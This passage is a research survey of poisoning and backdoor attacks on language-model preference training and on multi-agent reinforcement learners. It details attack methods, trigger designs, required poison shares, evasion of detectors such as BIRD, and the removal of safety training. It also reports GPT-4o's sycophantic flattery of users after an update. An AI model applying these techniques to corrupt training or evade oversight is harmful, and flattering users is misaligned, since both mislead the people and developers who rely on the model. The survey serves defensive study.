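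*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack that makes answers longer, which costs money when a provider charges by the token (a word or part of one). The method, RankPoison, only flips labels. It finds comparisons in which annotators preferred the shorter response, keeps those where a clean reward model gives both responses almost equal scores, and flips the ones with the largest difference in length. Flipping 5% of the labels raised the average answer length of a LLaMA-7B model from 63 to 86 tokens, while flipping suitable labels at random raised it to 74. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with RankPoison and to 13.7% with random flips. An owner who tested only for safety might not notice the attack, though a one-third increase in harmful answers is not negligible.

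### Is DPO easier to poison?

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models, mainly with DPO. In one test, the attacker altered 3% of the comparisons by adding a fixed sentence to the prompt and a mention of a company or political subject to the preferred response. The resulting increase in mentions, averaged over four targets, ranged from 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

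Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama-2 family, it was 67 points at 7 billion and 12 at 13 billion. The target mattered as much as the model. For Llama-3.1 8B, the increase was 47 points for "Trump" and less than 1 for "Immigration", so an average over four targets poorly predicts the increase for a fifth. Fu and colleagues also report a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the effect, which appears as a straight line when one axis is logarithmic.

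*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) directly compared DPO and RLHF with PPO, using the same Anthropic comparisons and the same kind of backdoor as Rando and Tramèr. When the attacker chose comparisons at random, the two methods were about equally hard to poison, each requiring 4% to 5% of the comparisons to be poisoned.

DPO did worse when the attacker carefully chose which comparisons to flip. This attacker first trains the victim's model on clean data, then flips the comparisons on which that model most strongly favours the correct response. The table gives two scores for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data. One is GPT-4's rating, from 1 to 5, of how harmful the responses to prompts with the trigger were. The other is how much a clean reward model's rating drops when the trigger is present.

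| Share altered | GPT-4 rating: random | GPT-4 rating: selected | Drop in reward: random | Drop in reward: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Altering a carefully selected 0.5% of the comparisons was as effective as altering 4% at random according to GPT-4's ratings, but somewhat less effective according to the reward model's. Without a trigger, the attacker had to flip about 25% of the labels, even when selecting them carefully.

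Choosing which comparisons to alter did not help Rando and Tramèr's attacker, who picked those with the largest difference in harmfulness. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of RLHF weaken such attacks. Another way of choosing comparisons might work against PPO, but they leave that search to future work. The DPO attacker also needs a clean copy of the dataset and must usually know which model the victim will train, because the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for Mistral and Gemma.

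*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) calls DPO "surprisingly susceptible" on the basis of this work, which is accurate for selected comparisons but not for random ones. A more recent result suggests that DPO is less susceptible. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons trained a model to criticise AI whenever the subject came up. The behaviour appeared in 30% of test responses from a Pythia model and only 7% from a Qwen model. One possible reason is that DPO rewards a larger gap between the likelihoods of two responses. A model can widen this gap by making the rejected response less likely, without making the poisoned one likely enough to appear.

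Filtering the data offered little protection. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three kinds of filter from image classification, which look for unusual internal representations, gradients or unusually high losses, and none removed most of the poison. Discarding the 10% of comparisons with the lowest losses caught 60% of the selected poison but missed most of the random poison. Checking the labels would not help against *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack on models that take both images and text, because it leaves every preference label correct and makes imperceptible changes to the images.

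### Calculating which labels to flip

Pathmanathan and colleagues select by a rule of thumb. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) formulated the selection as a mathematical problem in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. Their formulation is for log-linear policies, in which the probability of response y to prompt x is proportional to exp(ψ(x,y)·θ). The features ψ are fixed lists of numbers, and DPO learns only the weights θ.

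Let v be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and z the quantity inside σ in the DPO formula. The comparison contributes −β(1 − σ(z))v to the gradient, the vector the learner uses to adjust θ. Flipping the label changes this contribution to βσ(z)v, a difference of βv for any value of θ. The attacker can therefore calculate, before training begins, how each possible flip would change the gradient.

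Training settles where the total gradient is zero. Let θ† be the weights the attacker wants and g† the gradient of the clean data at θ†. The attacker needs a set of flips whose effects add up to −g†:

Σ βvᵢ = −g†, summing over the flipped comparisons.

This is like choosing the fewest arrows from a fixed collection that, laid end to end, reach a given point. The problem is NP-hard, and some points may be impossible to reach. Yang and colleagues give two methods. One uses lattice reduction, a technique for finding short combinations of vectors, and the other adds one comparison at a time. Each provably finds the right set under certain conditions on how the vectors lie relative to one another.

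If the sum misses its target by at most ε, the learned weights still lie within ε/m of θ†, where m measures the curvature of the training loss. Because features have length at most 1, flipping one label changes the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker must flip at least (|g†| − ε)/(2β) labels. With β = 0.1, |g†| = 20 and ε = 0, the attacker must flip at least 100 labels.

The attacker must know the dataset, the features and the training settings. Yang and colleagues tested the methods on artificial vectors and on vectors from the Reddit-based Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In an ordinary language model, training changes the features as well as the weights. Flipping a label still shifts the gradient by an amount given by an exact formula, but that amount depends on the model's current state, so the attacker can no longer calculate it in advance.

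### Discarding the most influential comparisons

The same property helps a defender. Flipping a label reverses v but doesn't change its length, so the score β|v| measures how much damage a flip could do, but not whether the label was flipped. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this score to limit the harm in two ways. Trim-K discards the K comparisons with the highest scores, and Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. The defender needs an upper limit K on the number of flips but doesn't need clean data.

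For Trim-K on N comparisons, they prove that the average gradient stays within

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

of its value for ordinary DPO on clean data. S is the sum of the K highest scores and δ is the next highest. The first term covers the information lost by discarding comparisons, and the second covers flips among the rest. The learned weights also stay close to the clean ones, provided that training remains in a bounded region.

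This bound doesn't show that the defence helps, because it is never smaller than S/N, the limit on how far K flips can shift the average gradient without any defence. For example, if there are 10,000 comparisons, K is 100, the top 100 scores are all 0.2 and the next is 0.1, the limit is 0.002 for ordinary DPO and 0.004 for Trim-K. The proof also contains a tighter bound based on the actual loss from trimming, but the defender can't calculate it without the clean labels.

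The evidence for trimming is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues tested the Trim-K defence on Stanford Human Preferences and two other datasets, mostly with log-linear policies, and found that it helps most when the attacker concentrates on high-scoring comparisons. If there was no attack, Trim-K discards good data without any benefit.

### False facts from user votes

The attackers described so far can edit the developer's dataset or work as annotators. An ordinary chatbot user can only type prompts and vote on the replies. Sincere votes can damage a model by accident, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied a user who deliberately tries to plant a false claim.

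The attacker can't write the model's response, so the prompt has to get the model to produce the false statement. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then votes for the false one. An even chance works well because the false statement appears often enough to be voted for, but not so often that there is little left to reinforce. In tests, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters produced the false statement 47% of the time.

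The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 votes, 200 of them poisoned. The attacker aimed to make the model treat an invented animal as real. After training, when Hillel and colleagues gave the model a choice between a true and a false statement about the animal, it chose the false one 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. An attacker who could write the responses directly raised this to 97%. General knowledge scores barely changed.

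The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At the usual amounts of poison, it returned to what it had said before training about both invented animals and false financial news. With 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Insecure code was easier to teach. With 200 poisoned votes, 60% of the programs the model wrote for test prompts contained the attacker's chosen flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something the model already knows how to do is easier than overriding a fact.

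Hillel and colleagues also repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO and describe the results as comparable, but the figures are far lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. They tested only open-weight models, and commercial services may have safeguards that they could not examine.

### Poisoned tasks for an unaltered checker

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoors in RLVR* that an attacker can plant a backdoor through the wording of the training tasks alone, even though no annotator or user influences the reward in RLVR. The attacker adds tasks with correct answers to the training set and does not alter the checker. Each task combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request so that the model tends to earn the reward when it complies and miss it when it refuses. Training then strengthens compliance whenever the trigger is present.

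The attacker added 200 tasks to sets of about 8,000 mathematics problems, 10,000 programming problems or 13,000 science questions. Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, each trained on all three sets. With the trigger, the models gave harmful responses 61% to 76% of the time, compared with 9% to 25% before training. They solved problems about as well as models trained on clean tasks and had similar safety scores without the trigger.

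The trigger accounts for part of the effect even without poisoned training. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the attack's success rate on an untampered Qwen model from 2% to 18%. After poisoned training, the rate was 59%.

The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's model but needs suitable tasks. Guo and colleagues found these by testing candidate tasks on several open models. Without a check that the candidates produced harmful responses with correct answers, the 59% fell to 9%. As with RLHF and user votes, training can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes shows.

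Guo and colleagues tried four defences on a 3-billion-parameter model. The most effective reduced the attack's success rate from 69% to 57%. Two of the defences, designed specifically for backdoors, had reduced the success rate of a backdoor planted through supervised fine-tuning from 79% to less than 30%. The RLVR backdoor's triggers are easier to find, though, because they are long instructions instead of a single word. In a small reasoning model, longer chains of reasoning did not neutralise the backdoor. The attack succeeded 83% of the time when the reasoning was short and 87% when it was long.

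An attacker who runs the training has a much easier task. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded models directly for complying with harmful requests. Using 64 prompts and no example responses, they removed the safety training of five models almost completely, with an attack success rate of 96%. This method threatens models whose weights anyone can download, but the result doesn't show what an outsider could do to somebody else's training run.

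### What the attacker has to control

| Attack | Training method | What the attacker controls | Amount of poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | RLHF with PPO | Some prompts and their labels | About 5% of comparisons |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | RLHF with best-of-N | New comparisons, including the responses, which also enter fine-tuning | 1% to 4.6% of comparisons |
| Wang and colleagues | RLHF with PPO | Labels, chosen with the help of a clean reward model | 5% of comparisons |
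| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Some prompts and their labels, chosen with a clean copy of the victim | 0.5% of comparisons |
| Yang and colleagues | Log-linear DPO | Labels, with full knowledge of the data and training | Depends on the target policy |
| Hillel and colleagues | KTO | Their own prompts and votes | 200 of 2,000 votes |
| Guo and colleagues | RLVR | Added tasks | 200, or about 1.5% to 2.4% of tasks |

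The attackers had different goals, so the percentages can't be used to rank the training methods by safety. Guo and colleagues did compare methods on a single goal, a backdoor that unlocks harmful responses. About 50 poisoned examples had as much effect in supervised fine-tuning as 200 did in RLVR, and RLHF was the hardest to poison.

### Number or share

A larger dataset makes an attack harder only if the attack needs a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of examples. In pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, attacks seem to need a fixed number. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They found the same pattern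 in supervised fine-tuning but did not test reinforcement learning.

For RLVR, Guo and colleagues report that 200 poisoned tasks worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes. A plausible explanation is that the algorithm they used, GRPO, generates several responses to each task and compares their rewards only with one another. If two of eight responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful response gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.7, however many clean tasks there are. The result comes from one study with small training sets.

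The evidence on preference data is mixed. In Hillel and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, adding 100 poisoned votes to 10,000 clean ones made the model choose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. But Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who installs a target policy by adding comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. Yang and colleagues' own lower limit on the number of flips also roughly doubles when the dataset is doubled with similar comparisons, because g† roughly doubles.

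Both results can be right. An attacker who wants to install a whole policy has to outweigh all the clean data that favours a different one, but there is little to outweigh when planting a single false news item, because ordinary comparisons contain almost nothing about it. Hillel and colleagues explain their result in much the same way.

For RLHF with PPO, it is still unclear whether the share of poisoned examples matters more than their number. Rando and Tramèr found that two rounds of PPO with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one round with 5%, although the model saw more poisoned prompts in total. They took this as a sign that the share matters more. But the second round repeated the same prompts, and the reward model had learned from fewer poisoned comparisons. They also kept the size of the dataset fixed throughout. A cleaner test would keep the poisoned comparisons fixed and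 add clean ones.

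## Experiments with several learners, and the attacks not yet shown

An attacker who acts as one of the agents in an environment may not need to alter anyone's rewards or observations. Its behaviour changes what the other learners earn and which states they reach, even though every reward they record is genuine.

### Poisoning a learner through its partner

In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) study an attacker who controls a learner's partner in a two-agent setting. The attacker replaces the partner's usual policy with a different, fixed one and waits for the learner to find its best response. This is open-loop control, and the partner's behaviour serves as the false environment. The paper measures the size of the attack by how far the partner's action probabilities move from their usual values.

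Their simplest example is the corridor game with a third option. The learner earns 1 for choosing the same side as its partner, 0 for choosing the other side, and a fixed amount for waiting. Suppose waiting earns 0.6 and the partner always goes left, so the learner does best by going left too. The attacker wants the learner to wait. Sending the partner right every time would only teach the learner to go right, so the partner has to be unpredictable. If the partner goes left 55% of the time, going left earns the learner 0.55 on average and going right earns 0.45, so waiting is best by 0.05. If waiting earned less than 0.5, the attack would be impossible, because one of the two sides always earns at least 0.5. An attacker who could falsify rewards would only have to raise the reward for waiting above 1.

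In larger tasks, even deciding whether an attack exists can be hard. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard by encoding 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If the environment is ergodic, the attacker need only compare the target policy with its neighbours, as in Rakhsha and colleagues' work. But the partner's policy affects both the learner's reward in each state and how often the learner reaches that state, so the resulting conditions contain products of unknowns. This difficulty disappears in ergodic environments where the partner's actions affect only the rewards.

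They also prove a lower bound on the cost:

cost ≥ ((1 − γ)/2) × max χ / (max|R| + γ max|V|).

Here χ is the quantity from Rakhsha and colleagues' bounds, calculated for the partner's usual policy with no margin. R is the learner's reward, and V is its value when it follows the target policy alongside that partner. The corridor game lasts one step, so γ is 0. Going left normally beats waiting by 0.4, which gives a lower bound of ½ × 0.4/1 = 0.2. A separate upper bound, for partners that don't affect the transitions, gives 1.8. The actual total change is 0.9, because the probability of going left falls by 0.45 and that of going right rises by 0.45.

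Mohammadi and colleagues designed two algorithms for finding attacks. The first requires knowledge of the environment's rewards and transitions. It calculates how often the learner would visit each state, treats those frequencies as fixed while it makes a small change to the partner's policy, then recalculates them. They tested it on a nine-state navigation task, where the learner does best by moving in the same direction as its partner, and on a warehouse task, where the learner buys stock and the attacker controls demand. The method found lower-cost attacks than versions that ignored the cost or made large changes at each step. Attacks became harder when the learner accepted a less than optimal policy, or when the partner followed the attacker's policy only part of the time. In some of these cases the search found no attack.

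The second algorithm uses neural networks and doesn't need a model. It alternates between training a simulated learner and training the partner against it. In the test tasks, the learner earns more the closer it gets to a goal, and the attacker wants it to stop short. In the one-dimensional version, the partner can block the learner's way. Mohammadi and colleagues trained new learners against each finished attacker, so the results don't depend on the simulated learner. With enough weight on the attack's success, the method steered learners closer to the attacker's target than simple hand-written strategies did. But in the two-dimensional version, an attacker trained against a random learner did about as well, and in the navigation task all the methods performed similarly.

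### An opponent's moves as the trigger

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in an agent trained for a two-player game. The attacker is a dishonest developer who trains the agent and supplies it to a user. The opponent triggers the backdoor by standing still for a short time, whereas previous backdoors required someone to alter the agent's observations directly.

The attacker first trains an agent to lose as quickly as possible, by reversing its reward and adding a penalty for every step. The agent must lose quickly because the victim's network gradually loses the information that the trigger appeared. The attacker then records games by a program that plays to win until the trigger appears and plays to lose afterwards. The victim is trained to copy these games through behaviour cloning, so the attacker doesn't have to reward it for losing.

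The table shows how often the victim won and lost 1,000 simulated games in each setting. The remaining games were ties.

| Game | Won, no trigger | Won, trigger | Lost, no trigger | Lost, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race between four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Race between two-legged robots | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| Getting past a blocker | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
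| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The victim won less often in every game, but its opponent didn't always win more often. In the two-legged race, the victim's losses fell by more than half because 69.3% of the races ended in a tie. Wang and colleagues write that the trigger increased the victim's losses by 4% to 33%, which is wrong for that race. The baseline games were between two normal agents, so they don't show how an untampered agent would perform against an opponent that stands still.

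Retraining on 1,000 normal games only partly removed the backdoor. The victim's win rate against the trigger rose by 7 to 15 percentage points in three of the games and fell by 5 in the two-legged race. Another 500 passes through the data made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the victim never unlearned its response because normal games hardly ever contain the trigger.

The developer in this attack controls all of training. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) describes an attacker with less access. According to *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), this attacker plants the backdoor through pre-trained agents that make only legal moves, without altering observations or rewards. Any opponent who knows the trigger can then activate the backdoor. The opponent uses a small extra network to decide when to do so, balancing the expected gain against the risk that too many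 trigger moves will reveal the attack.

### One saboteur in a team

In cooperative tasks, all the agents share a reward. MARNet, an early backdoor attack on such teams, altered every member, whereas One4All (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) alters only one. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes One4All's trigger as a certain distance between agents, to which the affected agent responds with a fixed action that makes the team fail. According to *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025), the attacker sees observations, actions and rewards but doesn't know the agents' policies or have access to the environment. Andam and colleagues list only observations as the attacker's target, but Yu and colleagues report that One4All has two versions and can also manipulate the agent's reward function.

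Fang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks on one agent ignored how teammates influence each other. Their attack, BLAST, retrains one member of a trained team so that its behaviour misleads the rest. After the trigger, the retrained agent's reward has two parts. The first increases as its teammates get closer to the situation in which the team previously did worst. The second counts how many teammates change their next action because of what the retrained agent did. To measure this, the attacker runs the simulator one step forward with the agent's normal action, rewinds it, and runs it again with the harmful action.

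The BLAST experiments mainly used battles from the video game StarCraft. The trigger is an enemy unit that moves in a set pattern near the saboteur for four or five steps. The saboteur then misbehaves for 20 to 40 steps. The attacker poisoned 2% to 5% of the retraining episodes. The table gives the team's win rates with two common algorithms for training teams, QMIX and MAPPO (a version of PPO).

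| Team size | Algorithm | Untampered team | With saboteur, no trigger | With saboteur, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 3 | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 5 | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |
| 8 | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| 8 | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |

A team of three would probably struggle if one member stopped fighting, so the results for teams of eight are more informative. Recordings show the saboteur leaving the battle and drawing teammates into bad positions. But Fang and colleagues don't compare the saboteur with an idle teammate, a comparison that would show how much of the damage comes from misleading the others. In tests with VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX, the first part of the reward alone lowered the win rate by 84%, the second alone by 16%, and the two together by 97%.

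The backdoor detector BIRD found only two of nine backdoored teams. It looks for a sudden drop in reward while the trigger is present, but the altered agent does not start its sabotage until the trigger is complete. BLAST shows that one altered agent can defeat a team. However, the teammates' policies stayed frozen throughout the retraining, so it does not show that an attacker can poison several agents while they all learn.

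Other experiments do attack teams that are still learning. Wu et al. (2022), in *Model and Method*, slightly alter how the agents choose actions during training, so that teammates would mistake the changes for normal exploration. The altered experience goes into the memory the agents learn from, and the team's performance falls significantly. Choi, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a short conference report, study false rewards in cooperative systems, including controllers for ride-sharing taxis. They report that small, well-chosen changes can degrade a policy that has already converged.

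### Learners that share updates or policies

In federated reinforcement learning, several learners work on separate copies of a task. Each keeps its data private and sends only updates to a server, which combines them into a shared policy. An attacker who falsifies one learner's rewards may therefore affect all of them. Suppose the server averages the updates from ten learners. If nine send +1 for some weight in the network and the poisoned one sends −19, the average is −1, and the shared policy moves the wrong way. If the server limits every update to between −1 and 1, the average is 0.8, and the poisoned learner only slows the others down.

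Ma, Etesami and Rathi, in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, study attacks in this setting. They note that learners join such schemes because each would need too much experience to learn alone, so a participant can't easily do without the others' updates.

Decentralised learners have no server and exchange policies directly. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack In Decentralized Reinforcement Learning With Theoretical Guarantee* splits a backdoor among several malicious participants. Each hides one component in the policy it shares, and an honest learner acquires the complete backdoor only by learning from all of them. The paper proves that this can work. The attack is harder to detect because inspecting any single policy would reveal at most one component, but the attacker needs several participants.

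### Unknown games and unknown learners

Researchers have proved much less about attacks on several learners than about attacks on one.

Liu and Lai's mixed attack comes closest to letting an outsider who knows neither the game nor the learners' algorithms choose what they learn. But the attacker needs access to every learner's actions and rewards, and must choose a target policy in advance unless the learners run V-learning.

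*Single-agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* studies an attacker who can change only one learner's rewards. It covers strongly monotone games, which have a single equilibrium, and algorithms that normally converge to it. The paper proves that the attacker can make any such algorithm converge somewhere else, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

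A simple market shows how this is possible. Two firms each choose how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. If an attacker subtracts 3 × (output − 2) from the first firm's recorded profit, the firms settle on outputs of 2 and 5, and the second firm earns 25. The amount subtracted approaches zero as the first firm's output approaches 2, so the attack needs less and less tampering.

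This theorem guarantees only an outcome other than the equilibrium, not that the attacker can choose a target policy. It also doesn't cover Markov games with several states or games with several equilibria.

### Attacks fitted to a team's algorithm

An attacker who knows that a single bandit learner runs UCB can calculate an attack that needs much less tampering. None of the attacks on teams described here includes a similar calculation, so they don't show how much it would help an attacker to know that a team uses QMIX or MAPPO. BLAST uses the same method against VDN, QMIX and MAPPO. Wu et al. come closer to such a calculation by modelling how altered actions affect the learners' memory, but their evidence is experimental.

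VDN and QMIX divide credit among agents in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. VDN estimates the team's Q-value by adding the agents' Q-values, while QMIX combines them with a network whose output never falls when one agent's Q-value rises. Suppose two robots each have a Q-value of 0.5, so VDN's estimate for the team is 1. Robot 1 disobeys the attacker, robot 2 obeys, and the attacker reports a team reward of 0. VDN then lowers both robots' Q-values, even though robot 2 did what the attacker wanted. The attacker may have to undo this side effect, or might be able to use it to influence several agents with one false reward.

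Liu and Lai's theorem covers learners that use different algorithms, as long as each has low regret. But a single learner that never stops exploring could determine how much the attacker has to falsify for the whole group. If one robot in the corridor picks a side at random 10% of the time, it will choose the wrong side in 5% of rounds, and the attacker will have to keep falsifying rewards however well the other robot has learned. Fang and colleagues used the same algorithm for every member of a team, so their experiments don't show whether mixed teams are easier or harder to attack.

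### How the cost grows with the group

An attacker may have to do more, or control more participants, as the group gets larger. Liu and Lai's upper bound on tampering grows in proportion to the number of learners, while the worst-case amount of tampering in Wu and colleagues' attack on offline datasets grows exponentially. Neither result gives the minimum tampering needed to redirect a large group of online learners.

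BLAST needed only one saboteur in teams of three, five and eight. The win rate against the trigger was slightly higher in the larger QMIX teams, but the battles differed in other ways, so this doesn't establish a trend. Mohammadi and colleagues leave groups of more than two agents to future work. They expect the calculations to become harder because the attacker must predict how the learners will respond to each other. However, they suggest that conflicts between learners might reduce the effort an attack requires.

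### Which games are vulnerable, and which equilibrium wins

For a single learner in a linear MDP, the convex program in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* tests whether an attacker can install a target policy with little tampering. A similar test for Markov games would be harder to construct, because each learner's best action depends on policies that the others are still changing. Wu and colleagues' programs can find attacks on a fixed dataset, but if they find none, a different kind of attack might still work. Mohammadi and colleagues' hardness result implies that no exact test for attacks through a partner is fast in every case, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

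Even when an attack is possible, the learners may not settle on the actions the attacker wants. The usual remedy is to make those actions dominant, but this can change rewards more than necessary. Suppose an attacker wants both robots in the corridor to go left, which is already an equilibrium. To keep "left" dominant, the attacker must falsify rewards whenever a robot explores. It might be enough to falsify rewards only in the first few rounds, until both robots prefer left. The total change would then not grow with the length of training.

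Whether this works depends on the robots' early experience and how they learn from it. The general theorems about attacks on games don't establish how long the attacker would have to continue. They are even less helpful for learners that never settle, such as two players of rock-paper-scissors who keep adapting to each other's last strategy. The attacker can stop the cycle by making one action dominant, but may instead want to steer it, for example so that one player wins more often.

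### Defences without a proof

*Single-agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* works out, for two algorithms, how their speed of convergence limits the amount of false reward they can tolerate. This gives the owner of a team some idea of what they could rely on, but the analysis is for strongly monotone games, not for neural networks that control a team of robots.

For backdoors, Yu and colleagues note that the state-sanitisation defence of Bharti and colleagues has a proof but covers only a single agent. BehaviorGuard, the defence Yu and colleagues propose, also works with several agents, but the evidence for it is experimental. It calculates a score by comparing the probability of each action with its average in clean runs, dividing the difference by the normal variation, and adding up half the square of each result. If an action normally has a probability of 0.2, give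 or take 0.05, and now has 0.4, it adds ½ × 4² = 8 to the score. When the score stays high for several steps, the defence can replace the agent's action with the usual one for that point in the episode.

For this, the owner doesn't need to know the trigger or retrain the agent, but does need records of normal behaviour. The warning sign also depends on the task. In the single-player game Breakout, backdoored agents' scores were more widely scattered than those of clean agents. In two-player sumo, backdoored agents' scores were unusually close together, because a clean agent's behaviour already varied with its opponent's. The owner therefore needs to know what variation is normal in that game, and an attacker who also knows this could try to train a backdoor that stays within it.

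## What is known from systems in use

Researchers ran all the attacks in the preceding sections on systems they controlled. There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory, and the example that some papers cite may not involve reinforcement learning.

### Tay

Zhang and colleagues give the chatbot Tay as a real-world example of the attacks they study. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within 16 hours, after it posted racist and other offensive messages. According to Zhang and colleagues, a group of users deliberately taught it to do this.

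Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, reconstructs the day from public posts. Users of the message board 4chan began provoking Tay at 11:00, with little success. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan. Repeating a message on request doesn't require learning. The blogger first wrote that the copied phrases had entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in later conversations, but withdrew this after finding no evidence for it. The blogger had no access to Tay's code.

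Some of Tay's offensive messages were not copies, and accounts differ on where they came from. The AI Incident Database states that Tay absorbed some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted, citing its answer to a question about the comedian Ricky Gervais. The blogger considered the same answer, which mentioned Hitler, an ordinary mistake by a program that builds sentences from a large collection of text. Settling this would require knowing whether the wording came from users that day or from text Microsoft had collected beforehand.

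A list of case studies mirrored by Hack Liberty classes the incident with Microsoft's chatbot Tay as poisoned training data, because Tay used its conversations to improve later ones. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot* (2016), the computer scientist Kristian Hammond agrees that Tay reused text from its users, but doubts that "learning" is the right word for cutting up and reassembling strings of words.

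None of these accounts describes a reward. Zhang and colleagues' imaginary chatbot has one based on the sentiment of each user's reply, so a user who pretends to be angry lowers the reward. Tay's users supplied text, and if Tay trained on it, the closest match among the attacks on agents is the poisoning of behaviour cloning. The incident is good evidence that strangers will organise to corrupt a public chatbot, but not that anyone has poisoned a reinforcement learner.

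*Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, 2023), a doctoral thesis, repeats the example and adds two more: cars that misread traffic signs with stickers on them, and recommendation systems that rank products too highly because of fake clicks. Xu describes all three as poisoned reinforcement-learning policies, but a sticker can fool a trained image classifier without changing any policy. Fake clicks are a better example of poisoning because a bandit algorithm may treat each click as a reward, though Xu doesn't name a particular system.

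### User votes in ChatGPT's reward

Clearer evidence that user feedback can change a model in use comes from an incident without an attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

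OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement on the episode, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

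A calculation shows how genuine votes can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while 60% of voters approve of the honest answer and 90% approve of the flattering one. If votes make up 30% of the reward, the honest answer scores 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 and the flattering one scores 0.83. If votes make up half, the scores are 0.80 and 0.85, so training favours flattery. At the 30% weight, an attacker could produce the same result by lowering approval of the honest answer below about 43%. This would take at least 39 false thumbs-down votes for every 100 genuine votes on that answer.

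How much the votes contributed in the real episode is unclear, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who had tried the update liked it. It judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of signal that had gone into the reward. An attacker who could falsify enough votes might therefore distort both the training and the user trial meant to catch the damage.

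### Deliberate cases

A limited search of news reports up to early December 2026 found no case of anyone deliberately poisoning the rewards of a reinforcement learner in use. Such attacks may still have happened, since a company might not notice one or might choose not to report it.

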